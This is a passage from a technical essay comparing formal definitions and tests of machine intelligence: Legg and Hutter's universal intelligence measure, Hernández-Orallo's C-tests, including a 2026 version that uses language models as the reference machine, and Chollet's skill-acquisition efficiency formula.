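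Compression affects only the weights and AIXI's predictions, so an agent that took the same actions as AIXI without compressing anything would get the same Υ. Legg and Hutter accept this. They would call even Blockhead, the giant table of stored answers, highly intelligent if it did well in a wide enough range of environments, however inefficient it was.

### Learning speed and built-in knowledge

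Υ gives some credit for learning quickly, because an agent that learns slowly can miss rewards that won't come again. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the reward halves each round. An agent that starts alternating ten rounds late can earn only about a thousandth of what it could have earned by starting at once. Other environments give the agent more time to learn, and may offer no reward until round 1,000. But the total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the reward still to come must eventually shrink towards zero, and an agent that takes long enough to learn will earn almost nothing.

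Legg and Hutter call an agent "data efficient" if it learns quickly from past data. They deliberately leave efficiency in computing power out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

However, Υ doesn't account for what an agent knew before the first round. Suppose one agent learns environment A by trial and error and earns 0.9, while another has the right strategy programmed in and earns 1. The programmed agent scores higher in A without learning anything. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a more general version of this point. It considers an agent that follows a table of what AIXI would do in every possible situation during the first k rounds, then repeats the same action forever. If k is large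 enough, the rewards after round k hardly matter, and this agent scores almost as well as AIXI.

This complicates comparisons with trained models. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. Υ makes no such adjustment, so a trained model benefits from everything it has already learned, whereas Chollet's definition counts prior knowledge against the system.

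### Estimating a score that no program can compute

No program can calculate Υ, because K is uncomputable and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although a real test can look for only a limited number of regularities. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct an orderly sequence that passed them all.

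In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a test. They built programs from random bits, ran each one as an environment, and averaged the agent's results. A particular 2-bit program comes up in a quarter of draws and a particular 10-bit program in one in 1,024, so a plain average gives simpler programs more weight without requiring K to be calculated.

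Legg and Veness used programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. In each round, the program read the agent's recent actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a round. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average. They dropped the limit on total reward because they had no way to tell whether a random program would exceed it. Instead, they used trials of a fixed length in which every reward counted equally.

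In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that ignored its observations and favoured whichever action had the highest average reward. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action, came next. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials, every learning agent did worse. MC-AIXI's position changed because it learned slowly, while the other agents kept their order. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it had more time to plan. Increasing how much of the past it considered seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

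The experiment shows that a version of the measure can work in practice and gives sensible results for simple agents. It is weaker evidence that the measure captures intelligence, since the main check was that the ranking agreed with what the researchers already believed. The result for MC-AIXI also shows that setting a fixed length for the trials brings back a choice Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid, which is how much a slow start should matter.

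### Dependence on the reference machine

K depends on the reference machine, so the weights do too. Suppose a different machine could describe environment C in 2 bits but needed 10 for A. The specialist would then score 0.25 and the generalist 0.029, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents. Legg and Veness found some support for this, since their results changed little when they varied the number of symbols or the order of the program's outputs. But these were all small variations on BF.

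Leike and Hutter showed how badly an agent can do in the worst case if it starts with a poor choice of machine. A predictor with a poor choice of machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it observes the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent, however, observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. If its prior strongly discourages an action, it may never try that action and so never get evidence that the prior was wrong.

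Their main example is a prior they call dogmatic. Suppose AIXI's prior makes one world ten times as likely as the usual mixture of environments. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. While AIXI keeps to the routine, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds stay at ten to one. Departing from the routine therefore has an expected reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, and AIXI will keep to the routine as long as it expects a reward above 0.1 from it. In a game that rewards correct predictions of bits, the routine could be one that gets only every third bit right, so AIXI would do worse than someone guessing by tossing a coin.

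A small difference between machines is enough to cause this. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind this prior needs only 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine. They can also rig the measure itself, because for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives a score close to the maximum. Hutter, who helped to invent the measure, therefore concedes with Leike that Υ is entirely subjective without a principled way to choose the machine.

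One reply is that these machines are contrived and that a natural one would not have such biases. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural", although some partial conditions exist. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow negative rewards and show that, on machines with certain symmetries, an agent that ignores rewards always scores zero, so an agent that does nothing can't rank near the top. But the symmetry condition doesn't settle whether chess, for example, should count as simpler than navigation.

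Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This can stop an agent from being trapped by its prior. Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee good results in the long run may mean taking actions that the agent knows are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also changes only the agent, so the weights in Υ still depend on which machine the evaluator chose.

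According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), mathematicians studying Kolmogorov complexity usually handle this dependence by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. But a ranking of two real agents will often depend on the machine, and the alternative is to choose one openly and defend the choice. Legg and Veness suggested that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that likely environments in the test would also be likely in reality. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine for a test of inductive problems, which makes a pattern simple if it is easy to describe in terms familiar from human culture. Both approaches give up some universality for a more relevant measure, while Chollet rejects the idea of a universal scale altogether.

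### Whether simpler environments should count for more

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, it isn't obvious that simpler environments deserve more weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They point out that scientists have found both, from particles to the molecules and galaxies they form, and from individual people to the firms and nations they form.

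They also observe that averaging over environments is only one way to make decisions under uncertainty. Decision theorists have proposed others that need no probabilities. The maximin rule selects the option with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each environment, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The three rules can rank the agents in the toy example differently, especially if it includes an all-rounder that earns 0.5 in every environment.

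| Agent | Υ | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.253 | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist | 0.001 | 0 | 0.9 |
| All-rounder | 0.141 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Υ ranks the generalist first, while the other two rules rank the all-rounder first. Minimax regret also ranks the specialist above the generalist, because it doesn't take into account how simple each environment is. Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory doesn't identify any of these rules as the most intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore assumes an attitude to uncertainty as well as a belief about which environments are likely.

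Defenders of Υ can answer that the other rules barely distinguish between agents when they have to cover every computable environment. One such environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has the same worst case. Others give reward only for entering a particular long password, and for any agent there is some password it will almost certainly never try, so every agent's largest possible regret is close to 1. Comparing agents across all these environments therefore seems to require some form of weighting. The weights must also favour short descriptions in the long run, because only finitely many environments have descriptions below any given length and the total has to stay finite. But this doesn't require halving the weight for each extra bit, and it doesn't show that the real world is likely to be simple.

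A more modest defence of the universal prior appeals to reliability rather than simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats reliability across all computable sources of data as the distinctive merit of Solomonoff's method, and doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to this. This defence supports using the prior for prediction, where the data eventually correct a poor initial weighting. It gives less support for using the prior in Υ, where the weights stay fixed and directly determine how much each success counts.

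Dominitz and Manski see intelligence mainly in how a decision-maker works out which possibilities are realistic, before applying any of these rules. Considering too few possibilities leads to overconfidence, while considering too many means ignoring useful information. They admit that "realistic" is hard to define. Genewein and colleagues discuss similarly restricting tasks to those of present and future human interest, but note that strictly excluding all others would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees.

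## Hernández-Orallo's C-test and his objections to compression tests

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, has been building intelligence tests from the theory of program length for almost thirty years, and is also one of the main critics of such tests. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test. Its questions look like the letter series in IQ tests, but their difficulty is calculated. The C stands for comprehension, which they defined as finding the dominant pattern in some evidence. Most of his later objections concern how researchers, including himself, have turned this idea into a score.

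### The 1998 C-test

A C-test question shows the start of a letter sequence and asks what comes next. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) list the sequence a, d, g, j with a difficulty of 9. The answer is m, because each letter is three places after the one before. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. It alternates between a series that runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the answer is g.

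These difficulties are values of Levin complexity, written Kt. For a sequence x,

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs that print x, of (length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps the program takes).

Suppose a 20-bit program prints a sequence in 1,024 steps, and a 24-bit program prints it in 16. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length gives 20 + 10 = 30 bits for the first and 24 + 4 = 28 for the second. If no program that prints the sequence is shorter than 20 bits or has a total below 28, the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is 20 and its Levin complexity is 28.

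The logarithm comes from a search method that Leonid Levin described in 1973. The method runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. It therefore takes roughly 2ˡ × t steps to finish an l-bit program that runs for t steps. The logarithm of this is l + log₂ t, which Kt minimises. A sequence with a Kt of 28 takes about 270 million steps to find, and each additional bit of Kt doubles that number. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin complexity reflects how much work it takes to find a pattern.

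Levin complexity is also computable. Once a search has found a program whose length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 28 bits, no program that is longer than 28 bits or runs for more than 2²⁸ steps can beat it, so the search is finite, though it may be very long. Legg and Veness complained that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo (2014) answers in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that the tester does this work only once, before anybody takes the test. Psychologists also put most of their effort into preparing good questions and throw out those whose difficulty is doubtful.

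A difficulty value is of little use if a question has two reasonable answers. The C-test therefore accepts a sequence only if no program of similar complexity to the simplest one fits the visible letters but continues them differently. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this rule. One short program prints the first letter once, the second letter twice and the third letter three times, which makes the next letter c. Another prints a once and every later letter twice, which makes it d. The two programs are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly better. Showing a sixth letter would rule out one of the programs. The sequence a, b, c, a passes because every short program that fits those letters continues with b.

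The pattern must also explain every letter without exceptions, so C-test items contain none of the incidental detail that takes up so much space when a program compresses an encyclopedia. A person gets full credit for finding the rule and none otherwise, whereas a compressor can score well by using many small statistical regularities without finding any rule.

People's scores on the test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. They also got fewer items right as the computed difficulty rose, and very few of the hardest ones. Since the difficulties didn't depend on anybody's answers, this decline is good evidence that Kt reflects something about what people find hard. The correlation with IQ scores is less surprising, because IQ tests often include letter and number series too.

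### A small program that did well on IQ tests

Five years later, a student project cast doubt on what such a score means for a machine. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program of only about 960 lines of code. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reported that the program did quite well on standard IQ tests, although it was far smaller than the chess computer Deep Blue. The 2012 paper was a response to Douglas Detterman, who had offered to have psychologists write a special set of intelligence tests for a computer and had doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

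Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the 2003 result unexpected. They concluded that the C-test had important limitations and measured at most a part of intelligence. Sanghi and Dowe's program took IQ tests, so their conclusion about the C-test depends on how similar its questions are to IQ questions. But anybody who had the C-test's small programming language and enough computing time could pass it more directly, without any other ability, by running the same search that the tester uses to check each item. To make sure that an item has no rival continuation, the tester looks for every short program that fits the visible letters, and this search also produces the answer.

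One reply is that the credit for such a score belongs to the programmers. In *AI Evaluation* (2016), Hernández-Orallo makes this point about AI in general, arguing that Deep Blue's research team beat Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. He recommends judging specialised systems by how well they do their task, and general systems by abilities they can apply to new tasks. By this reasoning, Sanghi and Dowe did most of the pattern-finding themselves when they wrote the program. This defends the idea that finding patterns takes intelligence, but not the test, because we can't tell from the score alone who found them.

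Defenders of pattern-finding tests also argue that finding patterns depends on many other skills, such as memory to store and match observations, and deduction to check whether a proposed rule is consistent with them. This argument is stronger when applied to people than to programs. A person who is good at series problems usually has a normal memory and can reason about other things, but an engineer can give a program only the memory and logic it needs for letter series.

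### Tests in which the agent acts

The C-test also doesn't measure how well someone plans, because the letters stay the same whatever the person does. Hernández-Orallo suggested early on that a tester could present the items one at a time and reveal the correct answer after each guess, or use rewards and penalties. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence took interaction much further, and he and Dowe regard it as an interactive variant of the same idea, but it is a definition rather than a test anyone can give.

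In 2010 they proposed a practical version called an anytime test. It was meant to work for any animal or machine, fast or slow, and to adjust the difficulty of its environments to the agent's level. A tester could stop it at any time and still have a score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

This required several changes to Legg and Hutter's set-up. Many randomly generated environments are useless for comparing agents because the reward is the same whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only environments in which, at every point, the agent's choices can still affect later rewards. They also count an environment's longest response time toward its complexity, to avoid waits of hours between moves.

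Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. One of their examples has three cells, each with a button. One cell contains a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1, pressing the black ball's button loses 1, and pressing the remaining button earns nothing. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball is never there, so an agent that always presses the first button averages 0.5. Always pressing the second, or always pressing the third, averages −0.25. Pressing at random averages zero, while following the white ball averages 1. Because random behavior averages zero in every environment, a positive average means that an agent has done better than chance, and a tester can combine scores from different environments.

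Researchers then gave prototype tests based on these ideas to people and to Q-learning, a simple learning method that Legg and Veness had also used. The results did not clearly distinguish the people from the program, and Hernández-Orallo later described the results of this work as limited. Since Q-learning on its own can do almost nothing that people do every day, the most likely explanation is that the prototypes missed most of what makes people intelligent.

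### Complex environments and difficult ones

The choice of tasks may explain part of this failure. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) points out that a very simple program can beat the smartest person on many simple tasks. A test that gives simple tasks most of the weight will therefore favor simple programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments have about 95% of the total weight under Legg and Hutter's weighting.

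The C-test uses a different scoring rule, which adds up the share of correct answers at each level of difficulty, with either equal weights or more weight for harder levels. Suppose a test has eight levels, and one agent solves everything up to level 4 and nothing above it, while another solves half the problems at every level. The two agents get the same score under equal weights, but the second scores higher if harder levels have more weight.

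| Weight of each level | Solves all of levels 1–4 | Solves half at every level |
|---|---|---|
| Halves with each level | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional to the level | 10 | 18 |

The agent that is perfect on easy problems scores almost twice as high under the halving rule, but the other agent scores higher if harder problems count for more. Hernández-Orallo thinks most people would intuitively give difficult problems more weight than easy ones, or at least no less.

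The table assumes that the levels measure difficulty, but the complexity of an environment is a poor guide to how hard it is to do well there. Suppose a building has one fascinating room that an agent can reach only by making 20 left-or-right choices in the right order. A full description of the building has to include the room, so the building is complex. But an agent that wanders at random has less than one chance in a million of getting there, so in practice its environment is simple. Similarly, an environment might behave without any pattern for 1,000 rounds and then repeat those rounds forever. It takes a long program to describe, but an agent with a large memory only has to remember the rounds and wait for them to repeat.

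Hernández-Orallo therefore proposes measuring the complexity of the solution. The difficulty of an environment is the length of the shortest policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns an acceptable reward there. If the threshold for an acceptable reward is 0.9 and the shortest policy that reaches it is 12 bits long, the difficulty is 12. If a 2-bit policy earns 0.78, lowering the threshold to 0.75 would reduce the difficulty to 2 or less, so the tester has to state the threshold. The C-test did not need to distinguish the complexity of a problem from that of its solution, because the program that generates a letter sequence is also the solution to it.

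Under this definition, an environment that always gives full reward has the lowest possible difficulty, however complicated its observations are, because the shortest policy is good enough. An environment that never gives any reward has infinite difficulty. The tester can exclude both by choosing a middle range of difficulties. The definition also removes the need for shrinking weights. An agent whose own program is 80 bits long can't succeed at anything with a difficulty above 80, because the agent itself would be a shorter solution, so its total is finite even if every difficulty level counts equally. This guarantee is little help with a neural network that has billions of parameters, and the tester still has to decide where to stop. Hernández-Orallo suggests that 200 bits would be more than enough.

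Program length alone still doesn't measure some kinds of difficulty. A short program can play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the search. Adding the logarithm of the running time, as Levin complexity does, corrects for this. A search of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would add 100 bits. The drawback is that the upper limit disappears, because a very short program can succeed at a very hard task if it may run long enough.

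Legg and Hutter knew that complexity differs from difficulty, and they gave the example of an intricate environment that always gives full reward. They still weight environments by complexity because they want the weights to follow Occam's razor, not to measure difficulty. An environment in which every agent succeeds doesn't change the ranking, since it adds the same amount to every agent's score. It only wastes time in a test based on the definition.

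So the disagreement is partly about whether the score should be an expected reward, as Υ is, or show how hard a problem the agent can solve, as Hernández-Orallo wants. His measure is more useful for telling capable systems apart, because they all do well on the trivial environments that dominate Υ. But infinitely many environments can share the same simplest solution, so the tester needs some way of choosing among them. He suggests using the universal prior, which brings back the dependence on the reference machine at each level of difficulty.

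### Agents that need to explain themselves

Randomly generated environments almost never contain other agents, which is a serious omission if people's main advantage is social. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite research in which chimpanzees and young children understood the physical world about equally well, but the children were better at dealing with others. They say that using the universal prior to evaluate intelligence might be like testing agents for life on Mars. They would instead fill the environments with other agents and keep those that do well, so that each round of testing includes more capable agents.

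A defender of Υ could answer that some reference machine gives short descriptions to worlds full of intelligent agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that such a machine may exist, but note that finding it would amount to writing down their own proposal. Their proposal has problems too, since it is uncomputable in its exact form and the tester has to choose settings such as how quickly unsuccessful agents die.

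Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011) argue in *Compression and intelligence* that living among others also affects what kind of compression is useful. They compare two ways of encoding data. One is a two-part code, which encodes a single model followed by whatever that model doesn't explain. The other predicts with a weighted mixture of all the available models, as Solomonoff induction does.

Suppose an agent has recorded whether it rained on each of 1,024 days. Wet and dry days alternate, with three exceptions. If stating the rule takes 12 bits and identifying each exceptional day takes 10, the two-part code is 42 bits long. Suppose seven other rules, each with its own exceptions, also give codes of 42 bits. The mixture adds the probabilities that all eight assign to the data, which gives 8 × 2⁻⁴², or 2⁻³⁹, so its code is 39 bits long. A mixture's code is never longer than the best two-part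 code built from the same models, because the probability corresponding to that code is one of the terms in the sum.

However, the mixture doesn't commit the agent to any particular rule. An agent with a two-part code can tell a companion that wet and dry days alternate, and add the exceptions if they matter. An agent using the mixture would have to describe all eight rules and their weights to pass on everything behind its predictions, and a full Solomonoff mixture contains infinitely many rules. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe similarly argue that averaging the predictions of Ptolemy, Newton and Einstein might be useful but wouldn't explain the laws of nature. Dowe and colleagues argue that an explicit model also suits agents with limited resources, which can't keep every hypothesis in mind.

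The best reply is that an agent can use the mixture for its own predictions, where the mixture has an advantage, and describe only the best single rule to others. Solomonoff's guarantees also depend on keeping the less likely hypotheses, since one of them may turn out to be true. The argument therefore gives an agent with ample memory no reason to stop using mixtures. It is a stronger objection to compression tests, which record only the total size. In the rain example, such a test would rank the mixture above the single rule by 3 bits and give no credit for an explanation that somebody else could use. Dowe and colleagues present their argument as a warning against a naive view of intelligence as compression, and they still think agents need some kind of compression.

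### Perplexity after post-training

Hernández-Orallo's most recent objection is to perplexity, the usual way of reporting how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits the model needs per token. A model that needs 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. He writes that perplexity was a good proxy for capability in the early days of language models, but that post-training and reasoning have made it unfit for measuring general capability. He expects the problem to be worse for models that act as agents.

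This is because developers train models further after pretraining. If they reward a model for solving mathematics problems, it can become much better at them without becoming better at predicting a newspaper article. A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its perplexity on someone else's text doesn't measure how well it will use those tokens.

Defenders of compression can point to the correlation between how well language models compress text and their benchmark scores. They could also measure perplexity before the later training stages to find out how much a model gained from pretraining. That is a sensible use of perplexity, but it measures an earlier version of the system than the one people use. A developer could make the released model far more capable by improving the later training, without changing this measurement.

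### The 2026 C-test

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a successor to the C-test, called C-test ONE, which uses language models to measure difficulty. The machine behind the original test had no built-in information about the world, so a program that produced the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro would have had to spell out every name. In the new test a program is a prompt in ordinary English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and a language model runs it. The program's length is its code length under the same model, so a natural phrase has a shorter code than a strange one.

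The difficulty of an item has two parts. The first is the fewest bits needed to encode a hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence correctly, given the terms already shown. The second is the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses in continuing it. If the model can continue correctly without a hint, only the second part remains, which was usually about 10 bits.

The method depends on it being much easier to produce a sequence from a rule than to recover the rule from the sequence. The tester starts with the rule, so a weak model can check an item that a much stronger one can't solve. For this test, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 rules and the sequences they produce. Repeated runs gave consistent sequences for 107 of them. The main reference model was Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model. By this model's measure, 71 items had no close rival, and it could continue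 51 of those either with or without a hint. Hernández-Orallo calls these 51 items certified.

One certified item cycles through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and stops after 13 terms, which include four tastes. Qwen3-14B failed without a hint because it went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. It also failed with the 30.8-bit hint "basic tastes". The 31.6-bit hint "5 basic tastes" worked because it implied that one more taste, umami, was left. The model used 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits.

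The twelve language models that took the test got this item right in 14 of 36 attempts. Their most common mistake was the one Qwen3-14B had made. Gemini had proposed a rival rule with only four tastes, but its code length under Qwen3-14B was at least 33 bits longer than the intended rule's, so the item passed. Somebody who learned at school that there are four basic tastes might reasonably object. Whether an item has a single right answer depends partly on the probabilities assigned by the language model used as the reference machine.

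Each of the twelve models had three attempts at every item and had to give the next five terms without a mistake. The models' average success on an item had a correlation of −0.79 with its difficulty, so they were much less likely to solve harder items. Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference models.

| Reference model | Items without a close rival | Certified items | Correlation of difficulty with success |
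|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 |

The weakest of the three, Qwen3-8B, couldn't carry out the rules of many harder items even with a hint, so its certified items cover a narrower range. But the choice of reference model hardly affected the ranking of the twelve models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between the three rankings. This is encouraging given the trouble that the reference machine causes for Υ, though all three are similar language models, and a very different machine might produce a different ranking.

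The result supports description length more than Levin complexity in particular. Leaving out the running time changed the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, and counting the characters in Gemini's original rule gave −0.68. With 51 items, the test can't reliably distinguish Kt from most of the other complexity measures. Running time matters little here because even a million tokens would add only 20 bits. Hernández-Orallo keeps it for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in tests where models act over long periods.

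He also checked the items by hand afterwards and found that three of the 51 had a simpler reading than the intended one. One used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, but all five terms shown were below 10, so nobody could have inferred the last-digit rule. Without these three items, the correlation strengthens to −0.84.

The most difficult items were too hard for nearly all the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, solved only two of the ten items above 190 bits in most of its attempts. The six strongest models all failed the same seven. GPT-6 Astra didn't take part. Ten items are too few for a precise estimate, and Hernández-Orallo puts Sol's true success rate on such items between 3% and 56%. A model with 14 billion weights could nevertheless certify problems that much larger models mostly failed. This is useful for testing future systems, because the tester can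 measure an item's difficulty before anybody has solved it.

### What remains of the compression idea

The new test still relies on compression, but the tester does the compressing. The models only have to continue the sequence, and nobody measures how many bits they would need to store it. An item can pass the no-rival rule only if its sequence is compressible. A program that lists the terms could end with any other term and stay about the same length. If listing were nearly the shortest description, every answer would have a rival, so the real rule must be clearly shorter than the list.

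SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in 2026, is closer to the older view that compression is comprehension. It also uses sequences of increasing complexity, but most of them are binary, and its designers treat cultural knowledge as contamination. They found that when language models were asked for the pattern behind a sequence, they mostly gave the equivalent of an instruction to print the sequence. Hernández-Orallo finds this unsurprising in such a narrow setting. He also objects that SuperARC uses a fixed list of sequences and has no rule to exclude those with rival continuations, so a model might get no credit for a reasonable answer.

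One argument for leaving cultural knowledge out of the test is that a model that has memorised a list can answer without working anything out. C-test ONE rates a rule such as "the kings and queens of England" as simple because Qwen3-14B's training data covered them. Hernández-Orallo accepts that some answers will come from memory, since he wants to measure the use of knowledge as well as reasoning, which he compares with crystallized and fluid intelligence. The test's generator varies how many facts a rule requires and how many operations it applies to them. For example, one item reverses the names of the months, keeps the first three letters of each and adds the month's number, which gives yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5.

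Across the certified items, success had a correlation of −0.60 with the number of operations Gemini had been asked to include and only −0.16 with the number of facts, so knowledge wasn't the main thing that made items hard for these models. But the models had all trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it in English and about Western culture, like the items. A person or model from a different background might find the facts harder than the operations, and no one could tell from the score which of the two had caused the trouble.

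## Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet designed his definition to separate what a system already knows from how well it learns. His premise is that developers can "buy" any level of skill with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge. Given enough data, a program can store a good response to almost every situation and reuse the closest match for a new one. Developers can also write the solution into the program themselves if they have the knowledge to do so. A high score therefore doesn't show how well the system would cope with something that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

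One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2. According to the blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, it practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It beat human players at first, but a few days later they had practised enough to beat it. Professional players have spent less than ten years on the game, so the program needed thousands of times as much practice to match their skill for a while.

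People too can gain skill at a single task through extensive practice. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes two students who practised repeating strings of digits from memory for about 250 hours. They reached 68 and 82 digits, while a typical adult can manage seven. But such training improves almost nothing else, and in another experiment, practice with digits did not even help people remember letters.

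Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what it knew beforehand, what it learned during training and how far the test went beyond that training. On this basis, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his benchmarks, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

### The learner and the program it produces

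Chollet's formal model divides a learner into two parts. The skill program responds to the situations in a task, for example by choosing a move in each position of a game. The intelligent system writes the skill program and rewrites it as it learns.

During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the task returns feedback. The intelligent system uses the feedback to update itself and generates a new skill program for the next situation. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. When training ends, the last skill program has to handle new situations without further help from the system that generated it. It may store information, such as which cards have been played, but its code stays the same. Chollet defines skill as the program's score in this phase.

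For a simple neural network, the intelligent system is the untrained network together with the training procedure, and the skill program is the trained network. For a traditional chess program, the intelligent system is mostly the team of programmers. Chollet's measure scores the intelligent system and uses the skill program only as evidence. He warns against crediting the finished program with the intelligence of the process that produced it.

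The division is harder to apply to people, who keep learning while they take a test. It is also difficult to apply to language models, because an evaluator has to decide whether the system begins before pretraining, in which case everything the model learned from its training text counts as experience, or after it, in which case that knowledge counts as priors.

### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

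Chollet measures all three quantities against a reference solution, S, the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the evaluation. If the task is to deliver parcels in office buildings that a robot has never entered, and the shortest program that does this reliably is 1,000 bits long, then K(S) is 1,000.

Priors are the share of S that the system already contains before training:

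Priors = [K(S) − K(S | initial system)] / K(S)

If describing S takes 1,000 bits without the initial system but only 900 with access to it, the system already contains 100 of the 1,000 bits, so its priors are 0.1. Only relevant knowledge counts, so adding an encyclopedia of birds to a robot doesn't change its priors for this task.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Each piece of training data contributes

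K(S | system so far) − K(S | system so far, new data)

and Chollet adds up these contributions and divides the total by K(S). A lesson that the system has already learned adds nothing, and neither does random noise. Experience is therefore different from the number of examples, because a thousand copies of one example count for about as much as a single copy. A system that forgets a lesson and has to learn it again, however, receives that information twice.

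Generalization difficulty is the share of S that training leaves out, even for the best possible learner:

Generalization difficulty = K(S | S′) / K(S)

Here S′ is the shortest program that performs best in the training situations. If the robot trains in one building, S′ might be a list of fixed routes. The list is little help in other buildings, so most of S is still missing and the difficulty is close to 1. If the evaluation used the same building, the list would be enough and the difficulty would be about 0.

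Chollet describes generalization difficulty as the fraction of the solution that the training-time solution "explained", but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained. The formula fits the rest of his argument, since he regards a task as difficult when the evaluation requires something very different from what worked in training. The shortest program that fits the training data may lack what the evaluation requires, which is why Chollet says that generalizing is not the same as compressing.

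### The full formula

For one task and one curriculum, the result is

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose robots A and B both reach full skill, scored as 1. A starts with little relevant knowledge and trains in buildings quite unlike those in the evaluation. B starts with a lot of relevant knowledge and trains in buildings much more like the evaluation buildings.

| | A | B |
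|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Result | 1.0 | 0.22 |

A's result is 0.5 divided by 0.5, or 1, and B's is 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22. The robots deliver parcels equally well, but A's result is 4.5 times as high. If B had faced the same generalization difficulty as A, its result would have been about 0.56.

Knowledge a system has before the test can lower its score in two ways. Relevant knowledge always increases the denominator, as either priors or experience. If it came from data that the evaluator counts as training, it usually also reduces generalization difficulty, because a program that does well across broader training already contains more of the solution. Knowledge hard-coded by a programmer affects only the denominator, because generalization difficulty depends on the task and the curriculum, not on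 the system.

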